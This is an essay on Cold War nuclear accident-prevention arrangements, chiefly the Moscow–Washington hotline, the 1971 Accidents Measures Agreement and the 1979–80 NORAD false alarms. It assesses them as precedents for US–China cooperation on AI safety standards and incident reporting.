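# Cold War nuclear accident-prevention agreements as precedents for shared AI safety standards

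## The accident problem between nuclear rivals and the comparison with AI

Between 1962 and 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union made about a dozen arrangements to keep an accident, a rogue act or a misreading from starting a nuclear war. They set up a direct line between their capitals, promised to report nuclear accidents to each other and agreed on how their warships and aircraft should behave when they met at sea. American officials also let the Soviets know how the United States locked its nuclear weapons against misuse. The arms race continued despite these arrangements. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's former national security adviser, and the political scientist Graham Allison put the two arsenals at more than 60,000 weapons at their peaks.

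Artificial intelligence has brought these agreements back into discussion. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on what Washington calls "super intelligence" and to open a channel for incidents involving it (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The two countries are rivals in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and neither wants safety measures to slow it down. People who hope the two will still cooperate on safety often cite the Cold War as evidence that rivals can. The strength of that evidence depends on why the nuclear powers cooperated, and the usual explanation starts with their arsenals.

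### Why a rival's accident mattered

A country has a second-strike capability when enough of its nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker in return. The United States spread its weapons over submarines, bombers and land-based missiles so that an enemy who learned to destroy one kind would still face the others. The Soviet Union also had all three kinds. When both sides have a second-strike capability, they are mutually vulnerable, because each can destroy the other even after being struck first. The doctrine of mutual assured destruction holds that neither will attack because retaliation is nearly certain.

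Mutual vulnerability developed gradually, and writers date it differently. A think-tank commentary, FAI's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), dates the doctrine's restraint on the great powers from the late 1950s. Kissinger and Allison place the American rethinking around 1969, but they also cite a 1962 American intelligence estimate that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. The Soviet arsenal was still much smaller then. The earliest safety arrangements date from that period, so they did not depend on the two sides having equal forces.

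Deterrence gives a leader a reason not to order an attack, but it has no effect on a short circuit. Suppose that in 1975 a fault had sent one Soviet missile towards Chicago. American threats would have been useless because nobody in Moscow had decided to launch it. Nor could the United States have removed the danger beforehand by striking first, because enough Soviet weapons would have survived to retaliate. The president would have had at most half an hour, the flight time of an intercontinental missile, to judge whether this was the start of a full-scale attack, and a wrong guess would have destroyed both countries. Each country therefore had a direct interest in the other's missiles being wired safely.

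Kissinger and Allison apply the same reasoning to theft. If rogue actors inside one superpower obtained a weapon, they could threaten the other, so both superpowers had reason to discuss the danger and describe their safeguards.

Safer weapons may also make a rival bolder. American officials held back from sharing weapon locks with Pakistan partly for this reason, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). They feared that Pakistan, more confident in its control, would keep its weapons at higher readiness and so raise the overall risk. Mutual vulnerability gives each side a stake in the other's safety, but some safety improvements may still not be worth sharing.

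### Accidental use, unauthorised use and inadvertent war

Three different dangers usually go under the name of nuclear accident.

Accidental use is a detonation or launch caused by a technical fault or mishap. On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. One floated down by parachute after most of its arming sequence had run. Parker Jones, a weapons-safety engineer at Sandia, an American nuclear laboratory, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion. The bomber had been flying with live weapons so that an enemy could not destroy it on the ground, a practice that protected the American second strike but also created the hazard.

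Unauthorised use is the use of a weapon without a valid order. Late in 1960, members of the US Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft. There was little more than a lone American sentry to stop an allied pilot from flying off with one, though no pilot did.

Inadvertent war is war that neither side intended, started by a false alarm, a misreading or a local clash. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and told his superiors so. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the false detection by the system's satellites.

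Each danger has its own remedy, so no single agreement could cover them all. Better switches would have helped at Goldsboro but not with the false alarm Petrov faced. A coded lock (a permissive action link) can stop a rogue pilot, but not a president who has the right codes and believes a false warning. A hotline can't prevent an accidental explosion, but it may prevent a second one in retaliation.

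### Confidence-building measures and limits on arms

Most of the Cold War arrangements are confidence-building measures, which are agreements on communication, notice or conduct that lower the risk of rivals misreading each other without limiting weapons. The think tank CNAS (2021) describes their usual tools as transparency, notification and monitoring. Arms limits, by contrast, cap the number of weapons, ban a type or restrict where a state may put them.

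The Moscow summit of May 1972 produced both an agreement to prevent accidents and an agreement to limit arms. The Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for how naval commanders should behave near the other side's ships, but did not limit how many ships either government could build. The first strategic arms agreement, signed the next day, froze the number of missile launchers. A government that feared falling behind could accept the naval agreement more easily because it did not have to give up any ships.

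Not all writers use the term "confidence-building measures" this way. In *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military who has long recommended Cold War methods to Washington and Beijing, includes the strategic arms talks and the 1972 treaty on missile defences, though by the ordinary definition these are arms limits. Lonergan uses the term only for voluntary, non-binding steps. That definition fits the US–China arrangements of 2026, which have no enforcement or verification, but it is too narrow for the Cold War, when the agreements of 1971 and 1972 bound both governments under international law.

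The main arrangements, including one informal disclosure, were these:

- **December 1962:** John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, describes American weapon locks in a public speech, partly for Soviet ears.
- **20 June 1963:** Hotline Agreement, a direct text link between Washington and Moscow.
- **30 September 1971:** Accidents Measures Agreement, on guarding against nuclear accidents and reporting them.
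- **30 September 1971:** agreement to move the hotline to satellites.
- **25 May 1972:** Incidents at Sea Agreement, on the conduct of warships and military aircraft near each other.
- **22 June 1973:** Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, a promise of urgent consultation when nuclear conflict threatens.
- **1 August 1975:** Helsinki Final Act, in which 35 states agree to announce large military manoeuvres in Europe.
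- **17 July 1984:** agreement to add facsimile to the hotline.
- **September 1986:** Stockholm Document, with stricter notice of manoeuvres in Europe and inspections on the ground.
- **15 September 1987:** Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a permanent office in each capital for routine notices.
- **31 May 1988:** Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement, at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches.
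- **12 June 1989:** Dangerous Military Activities Agreement, covering border crossings, lasers and interference with command networks.
- **23 September 1989:** two weeks' notice of a major bomber exercise each year.

The 1962 speech is the only item on the list in which one side told the other about the controls inside its weapons. The 1971 agreement required each government to keep improving its safeguards on its own. The other items concern messages, notifications or behaviour.

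### What "shared AI safety standards" could mean

People often mean different things by "shared AI safety standard". Here it means a test, safeguard, threshold or reporting duty that rival states both apply, jointly or in parallel. Proposed versions differ mainly in how much each side has to reveal.

A duty to report AI incidents reveals the least. One government tells the other that an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm through malfunction, loss of control or misuse, but need not explain how the system works. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) also proposes advance notice of major training runs and new military AI systems, similar to the missile-launch warnings in the 1971 agreement. That is a much larger request, because announcing a training run reveals a company's commercial plans as well as a possible hazard.

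States could also agree on thresholds or forbidden acts. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). Jiang also wants a common definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise both governments could sign the same agreement and allow their AI systems different degrees of autonomy.

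Common AI safety tests require more openness than the Cold War agreements did. Before the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described a planned exchange of testing methods alongside a direct alert channel. A *Foreign Affairs* essay, *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), suggests that the two sides could limit such an exchange by discussing how to organise teams that attack a model's safety controls, while keeping the specific techniques that work to themselves. None of the listed Cold War agreements closely resembles this. The superpowers told each other about launches and exercises, but they did not agree on a common safety test for warheads.

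At the far end, one side gives its rival a technique that makes the rival's systems safer. People cite permissive action links as the precedent for this kind of transfer, which also carries the greatest risk. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Developers can use it to instil whatever values they prefer, and American and Chinese developers may prefer different ones.

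Any of these could exist without a treaty. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls the loosest version "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons, and the two exchange enough information to learn from each other and avoid assuming the worst. Binding agreements would be a bonus. It is debatable whether this counts as a "standard", since the two countries may take very different precautions.

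### Who draws the comparison, and what they want from it

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them cover broader goals than accident prevention, such as international control of the technology, an inspection agency or a strategy of deterrence, and the accident agreements are a small part of the subject.

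Kissinger and Allison wanted the American and Chinese presidents to begin with a private conversation, advised by scientists from both countries, and hoped for an international agency in the longer run. Ruhl wants an AI hotline and an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement", and notes that an American national commission on AI had earlier proposed an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the 1972 naval agreement. In The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, Anthony De Luca-Baratta proposes a joint AI safety institute, followed by common standards for testing and auditing. The model is a research institute that the superpowers founded together in 1972, which did no secret work and so had little for spies to steal.

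MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want cooperation without the formalities of arms control. They prefer that the two countries exchange technical practices without negotiating over them, and they would leave export controls out of the discussion.

Critics answer that nuclear weapons and AI are too different to compare. Kissinger and Allison concede much of this, acknowledging that private companies lead in AI, that software is hard to observe or count, and that AI advances faster than diplomacy. The difficulty of counting software is a serious problem for a cap on AI systems, but a small one for a promise to call the other side after an accident. The role of companies is a harder problem for such a promise, because an AI incident may begin inside a firm that has its own reasons to keep quiet, whereas in 1971 each government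 owned the weapons it promised to report on.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) also questions whether a model built for two superpowers can work for three, now that China is a nuclear peer of the United States and Russia.

Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even when it shows that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a fair reason to study the history, but it gives less support to someone who cites the weapon locks as a reason to share safety techniques with China, because that argument requires the two cases to be alike in the relevant ways.

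Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that AI has no equivalent until the major powers share some idea of what stability would mean. The United States and China are already vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons, and the political scientist James Fearon, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that advanced AI will not change that. Whether each country is also vulnerable to failures of the other's AI, and whether its leaders believe it is, are separate questions.

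How well the precedent applies to AI depends on what conditions led adversaries to cooperate on safety once they had accepted that each could destroy the other, and on which of those conditions hold for AI.

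## The Moscow–Washington hotline

The hotline between the American and Soviet leaders came into service on 30 August 1963. It carried only written messages, although films have shown it as a red telephone. The two governments had discussed such a link for years, and they agreed to set one up eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which their letters had often arrived late.

### Messages during the Cuban missile crisis

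In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy offering to stop shipping arms to Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. Soviet military specialists, he wrote, would then have no reason to stay there. According to the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), a messenger brought the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. Embassy staff translated its roughly 3,000 words, and their telegram is marked 7 p.m. An archive note, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), says the letter went to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time. Moscow was seven hours ahead, so this was about eleven and a half hours after the letter reached the embassy.

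Other letters arrived faster. One dated 23 October, also titled *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), reached the White House about an hour after the time on the embassy's telegram. Because delays varied so much, neither leader could tell whether silence meant a refusal or a delayed message.

On 27 October, before Kennedy had answered the first offer, Radio Moscow broadcast a second message demanding that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy chose to answer the first offer. By then both sides were using the press and radio to save time. The White House gave *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962) to reporters as well as to the Soviet embassy. The next day the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told his ambassador that Khrushchev's answer would come by radio (*Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko's Instructions to the USSR Ambassador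 to the USA*, 1962), and Kennedy replied to the broadcast before the official text had reached him.

Radio was fast, but it forced the leaders to bargain in front of their allies and generals. For private talks, Kennedy used his brother Robert, who met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 27 October. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* records that Robert Kennedy gave the ambassador the number of a direct telephone line to the White House.

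It is hard to know how much the delay changed the bargaining. A faster cable would have given Kennedy a chance to accept the first offer before the second arrived, but Khrushchev might have demanded more anyway. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Miller (2020) attributes the escape from war to "some combination of deft handling and dumb luck", and counts poor communication among the main weaknesses the crisis exposed.

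### The memorandum of 20 June 1963

According to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017), the strategist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested to American officials in 1958 that the two governments set up a direct line. In July 1962 the Soviet Union included better communications between leaders in its disarmament plan, but would not separate them from the rest of the plan. In December the United States proposed a set of measures, including a direct line, that the two sides could adopt one at a time.

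The resulting *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) is very short. The line was "for use in time of emergency", a phrase the two governments left undefined. Each promised to keep the link running on its own territory and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government, but neither promised to reply.

Under a technical annex, the main circuit was a telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried the operators' own traffic and served as the backup. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, and each side translated what it received, so the reader had the sender's exact wording. Each capital therefore needed teleprinters that printed the other's alphabet, and each government gave the other four sets free of charge. The Soviet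 Union paid the cable rent from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid it from Washington to London, and they split the rent for the section in between equally.

Encryption could have been an obstacle, since neither side wanted to show the other its codes. Both sides instead used a Norwegian cipher machine that anyone could buy for about $1,000, according to the specialist history *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012). The machine combined each message with a random sequence of the same length, punched on a paper tape. The receiver had an identical tape, and operators destroyed the tapes after a single use. Used correctly, this method is unbreakable. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and had its embassy in the other capital deliver them. This let the two rivals share a security technology without revealing anything about their own.

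The memorandum left testing to agencies that each government would name. Washington sent a test message every even hour and Moscow every odd hour, usually a poem or a passage about nature or music, and never anything political. At the American terminal in the Pentagon, six two-person teams worked in shifts under an officer who could translate Russian on sight and, if a message was urgent enough, read it to the president over a secure telephone.

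American proposals were initially for a telephone. Officials chose text because a conversation forces an immediate answer, and in a crisis an outburst or an interpreter's slip could do serious damage. Text also leaves a record. Another reason was that hardly any voice encryption in the 1960s was strong enough for heads of government, and the better methods that came later were national secrets.

### The Six-Day War

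An American linguist who helped run the first machine recalled that its first real message told Moscow of Kennedy's assassination in November 1963 (eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*). The State Department's *Editorial Note* says that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first substantive message on 5 June 1967, the day Israel attacked Egypt. Both accounts can be true if a notice of a death does not count as substantive.

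Kosygin's message reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, discovered that the line ended at the Pentagon, not at the White House as he had assumed, and ordered a quick connection between the two. By 10 June, the two sides had sent twenty messages over the line, including Kosygin's first. Simon and Simon, who have studied the messages day by day, found that the Soviet side began all but one of the exchanges.

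Simon and Simon also found much that does not fit the hotline's reputation. The crisis had been building since mid-May, when Egypt expelled UN peacekeepers from Sinai and then closed the Straits of Tiran to Israel, but nobody used the hotline in those three weeks. When Kosygin did write, he asked President Johnson to press Israel to stop fighting but made no proposal of his own. He mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet officials drafted the message before the war and sent it to gain time for their Arab allies. Kosygin had inspected the machine beforehand and said he might need it soon, which fits this theory, but they acknowledge that Moscow may not have known what was happening at the front.

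On 6 June the hotline could carry messages faster than the two governments prepared them. The Soviet leadership settled its cease-fire terms overnight, then took about ten hours to send them. Johnson took another five hours to answer. By then the American and Soviet ambassadors were already meeting at the UN, and the American ambassador conveyed Johnson's position himself. A Soviet deputy foreign minister had to telephone new instructions to New York on an open line to get them there in time.

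One complaint in Johnson's answer did have an effect. Soviet newspapers had accused American aircraft of joining the attack on Egypt, and Johnson told Kosygin to check, since "you know where our carriers are". American diplomats had made the same complaint with little result. This time Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean, learned that the charge was false and dropped it from the Soviet press. But Kosygin never told Johnson this, and American officials went on rebutting the accusation for days.

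The clearest success came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the *USS Liberty*, an American surveillance ship. Johnson wrote first this time. Kosygin learned of the attack from Johnson's message, passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, which reproduces the official American account, cites the line's use in 1967 to prevent misunderstanding of American fleet movements.

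Two days later, with Israeli troops advancing in Syria, Kosygin warned over the line that unless they stopped, the Soviet Union would take the steps it thought necessary, "including military". He also asked for Johnson's views. The leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. Johnson made no threat in return and assured Kosygin that Israel had accepted the cease-fire and would not take Damascus. At Johnson's request, Kosygin contacted the Syrian government, which the Americans could no longer reach because they had no embassy there. The fighting ended that day.

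### The 1973 war and later uses

Moscow and Washington used the hotline again in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria fought Israel. Documents at the National Security Archive show that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used it to protest that Israel was breaking a cease-fire and trapping an Egyptian army. The official copy of his message, *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), is marked as received at 12:36 p.m. on 23 October. Nixon replied 34 minutes later that he understood Egypt had broken the cease-fire, but that he would insist Israel respect it.

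The most dangerous exchange of that war bypassed the hotline. On 24 October Brezhnev sent a letter through the Soviet embassy that raised the prospect of Soviet troops in the region, and the United States put its nuclear forces on alert. Brezhnev's softer answer the next day also went through the embassy. Dobrynin handed it to Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, who was visibly relieved (Dobrynin, 1973). By 27 October Nixon was using the hotline again. The *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev* endorsed a UN force for the cease-fire.

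Leaders also used the hotline during the India–Pakistan war of 1971, the Turkish invasion of Cyprus in 1974, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and at least two later crises. They never quite agreed on what it was for. In June 1967 Kosygin turned down Johnson's idea of yearly summits, saying Johnson could write on the hotline whenever he liked. A decade later, President Carter sent Brezhnev a personal message over it, which the Soviets considered an improper use.

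### The upgrades of 1971 and 1984

The hotline's first weakness was that its cable could be damaged. A Danish bulldozer driver cut it near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer ploughed it up. In a nuclear crisis, the link might also have to survive attacks on the places it passed through. On 30 September 1971, the same day they promised to report nuclear accidents to each other, the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits, one through the Western Intelsat system and one through the Soviet Molniya II satellites.

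The *Annex to the Agreement on Measures to Improve the Direct Communications Link* required each country to operate a ground station for the other's satellites, so that neither depended on a single system. Each would also have several terminals and be able to switch quickly between them, which reduced the danger that the loss of one building would cut the link. The satellites came into service only in January 1978. The radio circuit then closed, and the cable stayed as a backup.

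The hotline's second fault was its speed. The teleprinters sent 66 words a minute, so Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962 would have taken about 45 minutes, far less than the eleven and a half hours it had taken but still slow for an emergency. They also could not send maps. President Reagan proposed adding facsimile in May 1983, and negotiators met four times over the next year, even though relations between the two countries were bad. The *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) provided for American machines, which the Soviet Union paid for, and for encryption with random data on floppy disks. The United States would supply the disks for both sides until Soviet engineers could make them, so Moscow would at first depend on Washington for its encryption keys. The facsimile link opened in 1986 and could send a page, including charts and photographs, in under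 a minute.

### Did the line prevent a war?

Two weeks after the Six-Day War, Johnson told Kosygin that by using the hotline they had "managed to alleviate the situation". Simon and Simon only partly confirm this. The messages about the *Liberty* removed a possible cause of confusion, and those of 10 June kept the leaders talking while the fighting stopped. But the threat that made 10 June so dangerous had also come over the hotline, and Simon and Simon credit the outcome mostly to calm decisions in Washington. Nobody can show that a war would have followed without the hotline, because the leaders could also have communicated through embassies and the UN.

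The surviving record is thin, too. Simon and Simon count eleven known episodes of Cold War use and found only the 1967 correspondence readily accessible, though the State Department has also published messages from 1973. Soviet files usually record the leadership's decisions but not the arguments behind them.

The documented successes also concern wars between other countries. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers falsely showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. This was much closer to what the hotline's designers had feared, but apparently neither side used it. It seems they did not use it in November 1983 either, when a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet officials. This does not prove the line useless, since officers may resolve a false alarm before a president has a reason to send a message. But Johnson took 58 minutes to answer Kosygin's first message, and even Nixon's faster reply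 in 1973 took 34. A missile would have arrived before either reply. The line was better suited to stopping a slow crisis from getting worse, or to explaining an accident that had already happened, than to checking a warning of incoming missiles.

Some critics go further and argue that a hotline can add to the danger by letting leaders threaten or deceive. Kosygin threatened on 10 June 1967 and may have deceived on 5 June. Miller (2021), in the journal version of *Nuclear Hotlines*, accepts that this happens but still considers the lines a cheap insurance policy. The events of 10 June support Miller. Kosygin could have made his threat by radio or through an ambassador, and the Soviet government had issued a milder threat publicly the evening before. The hotline let him make his threat privately and get an answer quickly.

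Fast communication can also lead governments to act before they have useful information, though. That same day, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington arranged lunch with an American official to find out how the United States would react if Soviet forces intervened. By the time they met, the leaders had already exchanged their messages. If that exchange had gone badly, Moscow would have made its decision without knowing what the officer learned.

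### The American and Chinese lines

The United States and China also have crisis lines, and these have failed for a different reason. Karson and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. China also left a separate line between the two defence ministries dormant, without formally suspending it, in 2022, when the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. The defence line is slow even when both sides want to talk, because a call requires 48 hours' notice.

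China and the United States disagree about what the lines are for, which is part of the explanation. Zhou recalls that American officers wanted to discuss how ships and aircraft could meet safely near China, while their Chinese counterparts wanted the encounters to stop. When the Americans asked for a safe distance, the Chinese answered, "You are safest when you stay away." Anyone who takes that view may see a well-run crisis line as helping the intruder. Silence is also a way to show anger, and Karson and Koh describe the defence line's silence in 2022 as part of a broader display of displeasure.

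The Soviet Union usually had a reason to use the hotline. In 1967 and 1973, its allies were losing to Israel, which only Washington could restrain. In 1999 and 2001, China was the aggrieved party, and it was the Americans who urgently wanted to explain themselves. Karson and Koh, who want a separate line for AI incidents, recommend regular non-emergency exchanges and civilian hosts, arguing that military contacts are often the first to be disrupted in a dispute. Regular exchanges would keep the equipment working and the staff in practice, as the hourly test messages did between Washington and Moscow. Like the 1963 memorandum, however, they would not oblige a leader to answer.

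## The 1971 agreement to report nuclear accidents

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Accidents Measures Agreement in Washington on 30 September 1971, and it took effect the same day. It named situations in which one government had to inform the other, whereas the 1963 memorandum had left each leader free to decide when to use the hotline. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) contains the full text, which has nine short articles and leaves most of the judgment to the government that has had the accident.

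### What the articles require

Article 1 requires each government to maintain and improve its arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use of its own nuclear weapons. This duty applies at all times. Each government makes improvements only "as it deems necessary", so it judges its own performance. It does not have to describe its safeguards or let anyone inspect them, so if one side neglected them, the other would probably find out only when something went wrong.

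Article 1 is the nearest Cold War equivalent of a shared safety standard. Both governments promised the same result, and each chose its own methods. The standard was much looser than the one the Pentagon already applied to itself. Since 1968 the Pentagon had required that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and one in a million in a crash or fire. The agreement contains no such figure, and a government that thought its weapons safe enough could comply by changing nothing. Still, Article 1 gave each side a legal basis for bringing up the safety of the other's weapons, which until then had been a purely domestic matter.

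Article 2 requires each government to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The government whose weapon is involved must also try at once to make it harmless or destroy it. That government will usually be the only one able to judge whether it has to report the incident.

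A crash in January 1968 shows how much discretion this leaves. An American B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, a few miles from a radar station that watched for Soviet missiles. There was no nuclear explosion, but one would have silenced the station, and American commanders might have taken the silence for the start of an attack. If Article 2 had been in force, an American official could have argued either that Moscow needed to know at once or that the danger had passed and there was nothing to report. A government that did not report an accident would risk little as long as the accident stayed secret.

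Article 3 applies when a missile warning system detects unidentified objects, or when there are signs of interference with the system or its communications. Again, the affected side must notify the other only if the event could create a risk of war, and it makes that judgment itself. Giving notice is awkward because it reveals to a rival what the sensors can detect and that the system has had a problem. If a government doesn't give a required notice, the other side has almost no way to discover the breach.

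Article 4 is more precise. Each government must give advance notice of any planned missile launch that will go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other. Whether a launch meets that condition is a matter of fact, and the other side can detect an unannounced launch with its radars and satellites. But the article sets no minimum notice period and does not cover missiles that stay over their owner's territory, so the Soviet Union could test long-range missiles across Siberia to the Kamchatka peninsula without telling anyone.

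For other unexplained nuclear incidents, Article 5 requires each side to act in a way that makes misinterpretation less likely. Either side may also choose to send or request information, but neither has to answer a request.

Under Article 6, the governments send urgent messages mainly over the hotline and may use any channel for the rest. The agreement sets no penalty for a breach. Article 7 provides for consultations about problems, but only "as mutually agreed", so a government accused of hiding an accident could decline to discuss it. The other side could then complain or stop sending its own notices.

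### Negotiation beside the arms talks

Diplomats negotiated the agreement at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in November 1969. Early exchanges showed that both sides were worried about accidental war, and they set up one working group on what to tell each other after a nuclear incident and another on improving the hotline. The groups had settled the main issues by the summer of 1971, but the two sides did not agree on limits on weapons until May 1972.

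At first the Soviet side wanted more than notices. Its chief negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, made a proposal in April 1970. His American counterpart, Gerard Smith (1970), reported in *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* that Semenov wanted measures taken "jointly and individually" against accidental and unauthorised launches, and others to prevent a third country from starting a war by a provocative attack. Semenov's only concrete example was a geographical limit on missile submarine patrols.

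Semenov later handed Smith a note on the subject at a concert. Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, discussed it with Dobrynin that summer. According to Kissinger's account, published by the U.S. Department of State as *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told Dobrynin that the note seemed almost to suggest an alliance against countries that had committed provocative acts. He said that technical means of notification would cause no great difficulty, but that kind of cooperation would change the postwar international order.

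Nixon probably thought such Soviet talk was about China, which had tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969. In June Kissinger had written to him that Moscow wanted to limit missile defences to protection against third countries. Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside this sentence, according to an editorial note in the U.S. Department of State's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*.

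Kissinger deflected the proposal without flatly refusing it, saying that the president considered the matter too political for SALT and wanted to handle it "at a higher level". Dobrynin replied that the delegation in Vienna had drafted the clause and that he had had doubts about it himself. He said Moscow would drop it if the Americans objected, although a general agreement on provocative attack still mattered to the Soviet Union. The signed text does not provide for joint action against anybody, and its preamble describes the agreement as "in no way contrary to the interests of any other country". The two governments also dropped joint safety measures, leaving each with its separate duties under Article 1.

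### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The false alarm of 9 November 1979 was an early test of the agreement. A simulated Soviet attack, written to test computers, appeared on the live warning screens of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles and bombers. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) includes the memorandum in which Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the event to President Carter. The screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within a minute, officers noticed that the warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars had found nothing either. Brown wrote that an emergency conference had judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

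By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the latter without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but his account may be incomplete. According to another National Security Archive summary, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching. That is hard to reconcile with an all-clear in under six minutes.

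Moscow seems to have learned of the alarm from the press. On 13 November Dobrynin delivered a message from Brezhnev, and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance (1979) passed the text to Carter. Brezhnev referred to "reports" of the alarm and asked what sort of mechanism could allow it. He was especially troubled to have read that nobody had told the president or the defence secretary at the time. He did not mention an American notice or invoke the 1971 agreement, and the published American documents contain no sign of a notice. This suggests, but does not prove, that Washington sent none.

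It is debatable whether the United States had broken the agreement. No sensor had detected an object, so Article 3, read literally, did not apply, and American officials could also argue that the six-minute warning never created a risk of war. Article 5 fits the incident better, because Soviet forces might have noticed the fighters and the command aircraft taking off and wondered why, and a short explanation would have made a misreading less likely. Brezhnev's question was in effect a request for information, which Article 5 allows, but the article did not oblige Carter to answer it.

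The United States took three weeks to answer Brezhnev's message. Many American officials suspected that he was trying to frighten Europeans shortly before NATO decided, on 12 December, whether to station new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, called the message the start of a propaganda campaign and pointed out that the Soviet news agency had published the same complaint. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, disagreed. In a memorandum held by the National Security Archive (1979), he asked whether Americans would not also worry if they heard that a Soviet false alarm had launched a dozen aircraft. He added that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

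American officials explained the false alarm to their allies before they replied to the Soviets. A Dutch military attaché had a general account by 14 November, because the Dutch defence ministry expected a question in parliament. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1979), sent on 28 November, gave American diplomats an account for the other NATO governments. On 4 December a fairly junior official replied to the Soviet embassy, calling Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisting that American forces were under reliable control. Two weeks later the Soviets answered that they had raised the matter out of natural concern and had not wanted an argument.

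NORAD's computers gave three more false warnings within a few months. On 3 and 6 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip put the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles, so command centres saw reports of 2 incoming missiles, then 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. In a well-known story, Brzezinski was woken at 3 a.m. to hear that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. Kimball (2019) dates this to 3 June, while the National Security Archive, following the memoirs of Robert Gates, who was then on the White House staff, dates it to November 1979. June is more likely because the November alarm came mid-morning in Washington.

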